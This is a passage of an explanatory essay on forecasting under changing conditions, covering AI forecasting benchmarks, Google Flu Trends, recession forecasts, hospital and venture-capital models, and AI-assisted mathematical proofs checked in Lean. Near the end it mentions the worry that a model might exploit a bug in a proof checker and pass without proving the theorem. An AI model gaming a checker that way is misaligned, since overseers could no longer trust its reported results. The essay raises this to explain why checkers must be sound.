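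A language model then read each forecast's written explanation and ranked ten kinds of reasoning by prominence. Pre-mortems were among the top three kinds in 38% of the stronger system's explanations, compared with 4–10% for the single models. The stronger system also considered other points of view more often (20% compared with 2–5%).

Liptay and colleagues also emphasise the stronger system's attention to "wildcards", meaning unlikely events that would upset the forecast. The relative difference is large, but wildcards were among the top three in only 2.9% of its explanations, compared with less than 1% for the others. Because the stronger system differed in several ways, we can't tell whether considering wildcards made it more accurate or just accompanied the techniques that did.

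Experienced human forecasters then examined 130 of the Opus system's worst forecasts and found serious errors of judgement in 24. One type of error was the regime-change problem, in which the system kept extrapolating from a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, even though the system could read about the disruption.

The same system also made the opposite mistake, relying too little on what normally happens. In October 2025 a Nigerian university union was holding a two-week warning strike, and its president threatened that the next strike would be total. The Opus system gave a 72% chance that the union would declare another strike of at least a week by the end of the year. The stronger system's forecast was 30%, because the union usually allowed the government several weeks after a warning strike, and because universities close for Christmas. The union and the government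 reached an agreement in December without another strike.

News reports can lead a model away from a sound expectation in the same way. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten short news extracts. With the extracts, all four models were more accurate on finance questions, but three were less accurate on entertainment questions. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a single answer changed accuracy by 4 percentage points.

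Karkar and Chopra describe several kinds of error behind the wrong answers:

- Recency bias is giving too much weight to the latest news. One model correctly said that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. It changed its answer after reading about record highs.
- Rumour overweighting is treating speculation as fact. A model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its mind because of headlines saying that they might.
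- Definition drift is losing track of what the question means. Asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model read about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about that.

These models are over a year old, and the study did not test people on the same extracts. But the first two errors resemble base-rate neglect in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, where a vivid description led people to give the numbers too little weight. A forecaster told to pay more attention to new information may make more errors of this kind, because it is hard to recognise which news means the old pattern has stopped.

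### What people expected of AI

Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the *New York Times* that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes him as saying that people will still have a role in such situations. Past forecasts of AI progress test how well people do under those conditions.

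In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast a range of developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

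The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that actually occurred on this and three standard tests of language models.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. Their usual caution about change helps on most questions but probably hurt them here. However, all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four independent ones.

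The same people expected too much change in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slowly changing quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which suited those rules.

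In a later survey, experts and superforecasters estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

The survey question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. Under the Institute's rules, at least two years must pass after publication before that can happen. Mayland noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. His forecast would score well even if an AI had published a correct proof in 2026. In that case, the score would reflect his careful reading of the rules and be little evidence of whether he had expected the proof.

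People also underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity. Some superforecasters had warned that the test's design would favour an early win for AI, so they may consider the result less significant than it seems.

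None of these surveys shows that an AI would have foreseen the progress better. They did not include the models of 2022, and researchers can't repeat the exercise with a current model because its training data includes the results.

### Events nobody asks about

Forecasting tournaments can only include questions about events that someone has already thought of. ForecastBench takes its questions from templates about existing statistics or from websites where people have already written them. Karger and colleagues prefer market questions with a lot of trading, which means many people must already be interested in the subject. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered them nearly settled.

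The question itself also gives the forecaster information. Suppose a tournament in 2018 had asked whether a new virus would close most of the world's schools within three years. A forecaster who had never thought of this would then only have to judge how likely it was. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench does not measure the work of deciding which questions to ask. That work may be the most valuable part of preparing for something new, and tournaments leave it to the organisers.

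Another gap concerns questions of the form "If this happens, what follows?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says we still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. One of his examples is how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. In the simulated civilisation games, language models had difficulty with a similar task and often reacted as strongly to an irrelevant change as to a real one.

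An unforeseen event can still affect a tournament through ordinary questions. Anyone asked in January 2020 to forecast the number of airline passengers in April would have guessed far too high unless they were thinking about a pandemic. But a score that compares people with AI systems would not show the failure if both missed it. If both teams give an outcome a 1% chance and it happens, the bots' score on Metaculus is 100 × ln(1) = 0, the same as if both had given it 99%.

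## Prediction systems in use when conditions changed

A tournament includes only the events that someone thought to ask about, but a prediction system in daily use has to deal with whatever happens. When it fails, it may have overfitted its data, or the world may have changed. The people involved may also have had reasons to prefer a safe answer to an accurate one.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's Google searches to estimate the same percentage within about a day.

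Google's engineers compared several years of CDC figures with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches and kept the 45 searches that matched best. If p is the share of doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness, and q is the share of all searches that are among the 45, the program assumed that

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(q ÷ (1 − q)),

with a and b fitted to past data. When p and q are small and b is close to 1, this is nearly the same as multiplying q by a constant. If ill people start making half as many of these searches, the estimate falls by about half, even though just as many people are ill.

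The engineers checked for overfitting by holding back one flu season, and the program matched it about as well as the seasons used for fitting (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). But every season in the data, including the one held back, was ordinary.

In spring 2009 a new virus, swine flu, began to spread just as flu normally dies down. At the peak of this first wave, 2.7% of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but Google Flu Trends estimated a peak of 1.5% (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). Over the whole wave, the program picked up only 3% of the illness above the normal level.

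Cook and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found that people's searches had changed. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still rose and fell with the illness, but people searched less than expected for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia". The program depended heavily on searches about such complications of flu, which, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the volume it counted. Searches containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. The CDC figures may also explain part of the gap, because people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

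Google rebuilt the program in September 2009 with about 160 searches and data from the first months of the pandemic. It did much better that autumn, estimating a peak of 7.1% when the true figure was 7.7%. Later its estimates became too high, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a peak of 10.6% when the true figure was 6.1%. News coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also changed its search engine, which by 2012 suggested related searches and showed possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms.

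Overfitting probably contributed to the first failure. The engineers had only 1,152 data points to match against 50 million search terms, so some terms were bound to match by accident. They had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. Because basketball and flu coincide every winter, only an outbreak at another time of year could reveal this kind of accident, and testing the model on a held-back winter could not.

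The later overestimates look more like the result of a change in conditions, since the same amount of illness now came with more searches. Incentives also mattered, because Google improved its search engine for its users and its business and had little reason to keep it unchanged for the sake of flu estimates. This differs from the usual incentive problem, in which someone deliberately skews a forecast.

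### Using only last week's figure

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's percentage will be the same as the latest one the CDC has published. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, which could have made the rule look more accurate than it was. When the researchers used the figures as first published, the average error was 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

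The rule can't predict an outbreak. If the percentage rises from 2 to 3 in a week, the rule's prediction is one point too low. But a week later the rule starts from 3, whatever caused the rise, while a program fitted to past winters can stay wrong for months. Another simple rule, predicting the same figure as a year earlier, did worse, with an average error of 0.73 points, because flu seasons differ so much.

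Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success partly to its simplicity, because a rule with no parameters to fit can't overfit. But they also tested a regression that started from the same CDC figure and re-estimated its two parameters every week, and it did about as well, so most of the advantage probably came from fresh data. Google Flu Trends did not use the latest CDC figures until its last update, in 2014.

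Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, support this explanation. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, using CDC figures and Google's estimates from recent weeks. This cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures, and including them improved forecasts for the following weeks in all but two regions. Searches therefore contained useful information about flu, but forecasters needed to constantly check the relationship between searches and illness against new cases.

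Katsikopoulos and colleagues based their rule on psychological research showing that people rely on recent events when conditions are changing. This habit can mislead, as in Karkar and Chopra's study, where a language model got a question about share prices wrong after giving too much weight to the latest news. Relying on the latest figure suits flu because the percentage usually changes little from one week to the next. The flu comparison involved no human forecasters, so it tested a rule that people might use but didn't show how people actually predict.

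### Economists and recessions

Economists know far more about an economy than its past growth rates, yet they rarely predict recessions a year ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table shows how often private economists' average forecast was for output to fall.

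| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

These forecasts, made in April of the year before, were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Someone who always predicted no recession would have been right in 1,153. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions.

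Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting got similar results in a separate count. Of 469 downturns since 1988, the IMF had predicted four by the spring of the year before, according to a magazine article on Magzter. By the spring of the year of the downturn, it was projecting only 111, as BNN Bloomberg (2019) also reported.

These counts may overstate how surprised economists were. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that an economy will grow by 3% and a 20% chance that it will shrink by 2%. The average is 2% growth, which is a reasonable single figure to publish. The average would fall below zero only if the chance of a recession rose above 60%. A forecast of growth can therefore leave out a real risk of recession, just as a single weather forecast can leave out a small chance of record heat.

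Forecasts that give probabilities avoid this problem. In *Can Economists Predict Recessions?*, Majerovitz (2023) looked at 55 years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists how likely output is to fall. Their forecasts for one quarter ahead were fairly accurate but still very uncertain, and a quarter is much less notice than a year.

Most forecasters missed most recessions whatever model they used, so overfitting explains little of the failure. Regime change, at least in a loose sense, is a better explanation. Economies are in recession about 12% of the time, and relationships learned mostly from years of growth may not hold when a bank fails or a currency collapses. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, to see whether the rest were easier to predict, the results were very similar.

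Incentives could produce the same record. An economist who is alone in predicting a recession that never comes may lose clients, while one who misses a recession along with everyone else loses little. An economist might therefore expect a recession and still publish a forecast close to the average one.

To test this, An and colleagues looked at booms, where forecasters have no bad news to deliver. Economists missed those too, and even in December of a boom year, their average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. The researchers take this as some evidence that economists lack the information or models to predict unusual years, rather than the incentive. The result counts against a simple reluctance to announce bad news, but it doesn't rule out a fear of standing out, which would also keep forecasts close to the average before a boom.

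Slow revision is another possible cause. When economists raised a growth forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically raised it by another 0.35 points by the following October. If they had used all the available news at once, the first change would not have helped to predict the second. This resembles the behavior of the chess players who kept looking at squares that mattered for their first idea. The researchers found no clear sign of gradual revision in recession years, perhaps because the bad news was by then too obvious to absorb slowly, but their estimate for those years is imprecise.

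More recently, economists made the opposite mistake. Fortune (2023) reported that most of them had expected a US recession in 2022, but it had not arrived by July 2023. This fits the idea that forecasters stay close to one another, because those who predicted a recession were agreeing with the majority.

Relying on the past can also cause a false alarm. In *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024), the economist Steve Hanke explains why he and John Greenwood wrongly forecast a recession for late 2023. The US money supply had grown at an unprecedented rate after the pandemic began, but they relied on historical patterns to predict when the extra money would run out and a recession would begin.

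### Hospital software during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed who went to hospital and why, which was a problem for software trained on data from earlier patients. Many US hospitals use a program from the company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% at 24 hospitals early in the pandemic. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off in April 2020.

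Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average. The increase alone therefore does not prove that the program had become less accurate. But COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing, so signs that had often indicated bacterial sepsis now often had another cause.

Christopher Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on pre-pandemic records from an emergency department in Southampton, England, to predict which patients would need admission to hospital. They then took pairs of patients, one admitted and one not, and measured how often the model gave the admitted patient the higher risk. It did so for 85.6% of pairs from before the pandemic and 82.6% of pairs from during it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

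That is a real but modest loss, considering how much hospitals had changed. Overfitting probably didn't cause it, because the model had done well on pre-pandemic patients it hadn't been trained on. Most of the patterns it had learned presumably still held, such as elderly patients with abnormal test results often needing a bed. But a score based on ranking can miss other faults. If every patient's risk doubled, a model could still rank patients perfectly while predicting half as many admissions as occurred, and a hospital that used those predictions to plan its beds would run short.

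Incentives affect how hospitals use alerts, though they probably explain little about the Southampton result. A missed case of sepsis can kill someone, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, so a hospital may reasonably choose a setting that produces many false alarms. When conditions change, that setting can produce more alerts than the staff can check.

### Investors who look for past successes

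Venture capitalists earn little or nothing from most of the startups they invest in, and hope that a few will become very valuable. *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) examines what happened when some venture capital firms adopted machine learning to choose startups. These firms use a program that tracks new companies and scores them by comparing them with earlier ones whose results are known.

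In *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025), an interview published by HEC Paris, Bonelli says he measured novelty by comparing the text of each startup's business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture capitalists had already funded. He called a startup "backward-similar" if the descriptions were close.

Firms that adopted the technology invested more in startups that resembled earlier ones. Among these startups, the firms became better at finding those that survived and raised more money. They also became less likely to fund the rare companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

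Firms that already wanted safer investments might have been more likely to buy the technology. To address this, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software companies much cheaper to start. Investors in the affected industries suddenly had many more startups to assess, which gave them a reason to automate. The results suggest that the technology caused the change in investments, but cheap computing could also have influenced investors' choices in other ways, for example by encouraging many similar companies to start at once.

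The programs predicted well for companies like those in their data, but missed the exceptional ones even without a change in the world. Rare successes leave few examples to learn from, and the next may look very different from earlier ones. This case is therefore closer to the weather model trained without strong hurricanes than to a regime change or overfitting in the usual sense.

Whether the investors made a mistake depends on what they wanted. Suppose one fund puts £1 million into each of 100 startups, and 60 of them return £2 million each, for a total of £120 million. Another fund has only 40 such companies, but one more returns £100 million, for a total of £180 million. The first fund has more successes but makes less money. Its manager might still prefer a steady record, especially when asking clients to pay into the next fund. The investors who backed fewer exceptional companies also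 avoided some failures, so they may not have earned less.

The Communications of the ACM column that uses Bonelli's study to argue against relying on AI prediction also cites a study in which disagreement among human judges was the best predictor of a startup's eventual success. A program that gives each startup a single score may lose that information.

But human investors also look for founders who resemble past successes. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) compared venture capitalists' choices among French startups with a machine-learning model's predictions. The investors backed some companies that the model predicted would do badly and passed over others that it predicted would do well. They favoured founders with certain traits, such as an elite education. Those traits were more common among successful entrepreneurs, but the investors gave them more weight than the evidence justified. In this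 case, a program trained on past data could have led them to consider a wider range of founders.

### Who was responsible for the failure

Cases like these become well known because something went wrong. One bad winter strongly affected the reputation of Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman found that its average squared error across US regions was 5.8 in 2012–13 but between 0.27 and 0.55 in each of the other five seasons they examined. Few people write papers about a program that kept working when conditions changed, and companies seldom publish their internal failures, so famous cases can't show how often such systems fail. An and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every year for every country in their data, including years when nothing unusual happened.

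The cases also aren't a fair comparison of people and machines. No group of people tried to estimate flu from the searches Google's program used, and no machine-learning system forecast those 153 recessions from the information economists had at the time. Even Lyonnet and Stern's comparison is unequal, because investors can meet founders and learn things that aren't in any database.

People also decide how a machine is built, when to update it and whether to trust it. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would update its flu model every year. But the US version from 2009 stayed in use until 2013, including the winter when its errors were largest, while the CDC published new figures that showed it was wrong. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that when the engineers returned to the problem, they asked whether their model was too simple.

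## Whether AI can discover what is not in its data

Flu estimates and recession forecasts are attempts to anticipate events. Discovery means producing an idea that nobody had before, such as a scientific law or a mathematical proof. Someone can be good at one without being good at the other. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records of earlier ones without knowing what caused them. Charles Darwin explained how new species arise but could not have predicted which would appear next.

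If learning from past data limited a system to what that data contains, discovery should be especially hard for it. A genuine discovery by a language model would be evidence against the claim that such models miss what is new, but it would not show that the model could foresee a pandemic.

The answer depends largely on what "not in its data" means. Some results that nobody has written down follow logically from what people have written. New theorems, for example, follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Other ideas don't follow from what people knew before. Albert Einstein's theory of gravity can't be deduced from Isaac Newton's physics, because the two partly contradict each other.

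### The argument from general relativity

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the sceptical case, with Einstein's general relativity as its main example. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans.

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans came from it, so these beans are white.
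- Induction infers a rule from cases. Every bean taken from the bag so far was white, so all the beans in it are probably white.
- Abduction guesses an explanation. There are white beans on the table next to the bag, so perhaps they came from it.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump" to a new explanation.

When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, physicists had almost no data that conflicted with Newton's theory, apart from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Zahavy argues that a program that changed its theory only to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. If it had detected the anomaly, it might well have proposed an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did.

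In Newton's theory, an object has an inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on. If g is the strength of gravity and a is the acceleration of a falling object, then

inertial mass × a = gravitational mass × g.

Experiments had shown that an object's inertial and gravitational masses are equal to about one part in a billion, so everything falls at the same rate, but Newton's theory didn't explain why. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist releases several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they were falling on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

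Einstein needed another eight years to find the equations. In 1912–13 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close, then rejected the right approach because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly find the equations if given Einstein's starting assumptions. He doubts that it could have produced those assumptions, because Einstein reached them by imagining physical sensations and a language model has only symbols. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

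The paper reports no experiment, and parts of its argument are open to question. A program fitted to the positions of planets would indeed have had few errors to learn from, but developers train language models on text and then by trial and error on problems. Einstein also had a reason to look for a new theory, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory that nothing travels faster than light. Zahavy thinks an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature, but points out that finding a contradiction is easier than resolving it.

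"Abduction" also covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Guessing where the beans came from means choosing a familiar explanation, whereas Einstein had to invent one. Zahavy says that the ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, require an abductive leap, and models can now solve most of them. He answers that the puzzles leave out physical imagination. His claim therefore depends on whether a discovery like Einstein's needs sensory experience, or whether the many written descriptions of falling objects would be enough. Sensory experience alone was not enough, since every other physicist in 1907 had it too.

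### The Einstein test

The proposed "Einstein test" would check whether an AI system could make a past scientific breakthrough using only what scientists knew beforehand. Experts would choose the breakthrough, collect the knowledge that preceded it and check that the system had learned from nothing else. They would then give the system the problem that scientists faced at the time. The system could request experiments, and a human team would supply any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. To pass, the system would have to reach a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

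Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The model's training data could therefore include the jump to this principle, leaving mainly the work that Zahavy thinks an AI could do. A 1906 cutoff would test Zahavy's argument better.

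If a model with a 1906 cutoff passed the test, that would refute the claim that learning from old texts can't lead to a fundamentally new theory. The organisers would have to avoid giving the model hints. Even telling it that gravity needs a new explanation would give away part of Einstein's contribution, because few physicists in 1907 thought so.

Failure would be harder to interpret. Vintage models are small and were trained on poor scans, so a larger model with the same cutoff might succeed. Failure also wouldn't show that AI differs from people, because nearly all physicists of the time would have failed the same test.

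*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a method that needs fewer resources and works with existing models. It turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms, to distinguish rediscovery from recall. But a model trained on text about a discovery might still recognise it without those terms.

### Three results in mathematics

Open problems avoid this difficulty because there is no solution for the model to remember. In 2026 AI settled several famous ones. A system could settle such a problem by searching through many possibilities, combining known methods in a new way, or introducing a new concept.

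In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a square grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs. Erdős found that with more points, a carefully chosen grid spacing gives more pairs than unit spacing does. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

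Romik, in *A historic day for mathematics*, called the result AI's first breakthrough on an important, well-known research problem. The arrangements came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary number system. Erdős's grid corresponds to one of the simplest extensions, and the model used much more complicated ones. The result was mostly a new combination of existing tools, which people had not used this way on this problem. People had posed the question, and nine outside mathematicians verified the answer.

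The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is about when a calculation can be reversed. For example, the polynomial rule u = x + y², v = y turns the pair (x, y) into (u, v), and another polynomial rule, x = u − v², y = v, reverses it. The Jacobian determinant describes how a rule stretches or shrinks small regions, and here it equals 1 everywhere. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a rule with a nonzero determinant is reversible near each point. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial rule has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, a single polynomial rule reverses it everywhere.

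In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample has three variables and is 216 characters long. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

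Tao says that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Three polynomials of degree up to five in three variables have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ combinations. Fable must have narrowed the search in a way it could only have learned from earlier mathematics or from its own attempts, so expectations from the past helped it find something new in this case.

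The result also went against the prevailing view. According to a New Scientist report reproduced by Human Progress, academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture true. Felin and Holweg expected a language model to repeat the majority view in its texts, as their imaginary model of 1633 would have done when asked whether the Earth moves. The result is a good counterexample to that expectation, though people chose the problem and may have suggested which way to look.

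### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the three results concerns prime numbers, which can be divided only by one and themselves. Near a large number t, roughly one number in every ln t is prime. Adding up this density gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number x. For a million, the estimate is about 130 too high, since the true figure is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

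√x × ln x ÷ (8π),

which is about 550 when x is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis itself in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros control the size of these errors. It places all of the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, on a single line.

An earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, Claude instead raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to be on the critical line from 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The mathematician James Maynard told TechSpot that none of the approaches involved offered a path to one.

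On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. He describes it as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the hypothesis, so Maynard may well have been right about the approaches used in August. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work for the real one. He and Claude then imitated the repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a very long chain, with about 1,000 links for a sum of a million terms.

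Alpöge supplied the overall strategy, and Claude supplied important steps and much of the technical knowledge. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Both relied on more than a century of other people's mathematics.

By this account, the proof is at least a very ambitious combination of known methods. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used an automatic analysis to compare it with four other proofs, three of them by people. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields of mathematics, about 12 out of 35, and had the highest share of links between steps that crossed from one field to another, at 29%. Its extraordinary length gave it more room to cover many fields. Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, compares the approach to how the computer Deep Blue searched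 through moves to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison understates the difficulty, because there are far too many possible steps to find a proof this long without good guesses about which to try.

It is still unclear whether the proof contains a new concept. Zador says mathematicians have seen no new kind of mathematics in it so far, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers it too early to judge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects most of it is unnecessary.

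Number theorists no longer assume that whoever produces a proof understands it. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) compared Alpöge to someone who had found a book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, though Persiflage then agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive. A proof that nobody fully understands still settles the question and is still a result that was not in Claude's data. But recognising an important new concept takes time, because we usually judge it by what people can do with it elsewhere.

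A less famous result may be a clearer case of a new method. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used ChatGPT to resolve a conjecture that experts had failed to settle. The model used a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe the method may have further uses.

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis sooner than people expected. Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve any further Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. Existing models could already produce the proof by then, but neither past mathematics nor past AI progress had led forecasters to expect it.

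### What a proof checker makes possible

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a subtly different one, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. One of these programs checked everything in less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

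Fast, reliable checking changes how much a predictor's expectations limit it. Suppose a model thinks of the right approach only once in 1,000 attempts. If it has to give one answer, it will almost certainly be wrong. If it can make 5,000 independent attempts and a program rejects all the bad ones, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The model still gives the right approach a low probability, but this no longer matters much if the approach appears in at least one attempt, because a checker can then pick it out. If the approach comes up only once in a trillion attempts, however, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it.

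The checker also has to be hard to fool, because a large search is likely to find any loophole. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

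This helps explain why AI made such fast progress in mathematics but slower progress in some other fields. It is not a reason to dismiss the discoveries, since human mathematicians also try ideas, find mistakes and start again, and the Wright brothers used a wind tunnel to reject bad wings.

### Discovery by experiment

Scientists need experiments as well as logic to check a theory about nature. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test of whether AI can check theories by experiment in unfamiliar conditions. ARIA built a system called Albert that divides scientific work among several AI agents. One makes initial observations, another proposes hypotheses and a third operates simulated instruments. The researchers put Albert in five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics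 and causal inference, where it had to use trial and error to discover hidden laws unlike those on Earth.

Performance had risen sharply with models released over the previous six months, though it varied a lot between worlds and between models. In a related task, finding the best way to mix 40 base compounds, the researchers tried four designs for Albert. More elaborate software around the model brought almost no automatic benefit, so improvements in the models probably mattered more.

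These worlds test novelty better than old discoveries do, because a model cannot recall a law that someone has just invented. They are also easier than real science in one respect. The researchers had to express every law in a computer program, and they chose Albert's instruments, so it never had to work out that it needed to measure something nobody had thought of measuring.

Real experiments also take time and money, so a scientist can try far fewer ideas than a program searching for a proof. A scientist who measures a small improvement still doesn't know whether a much larger one is possible.

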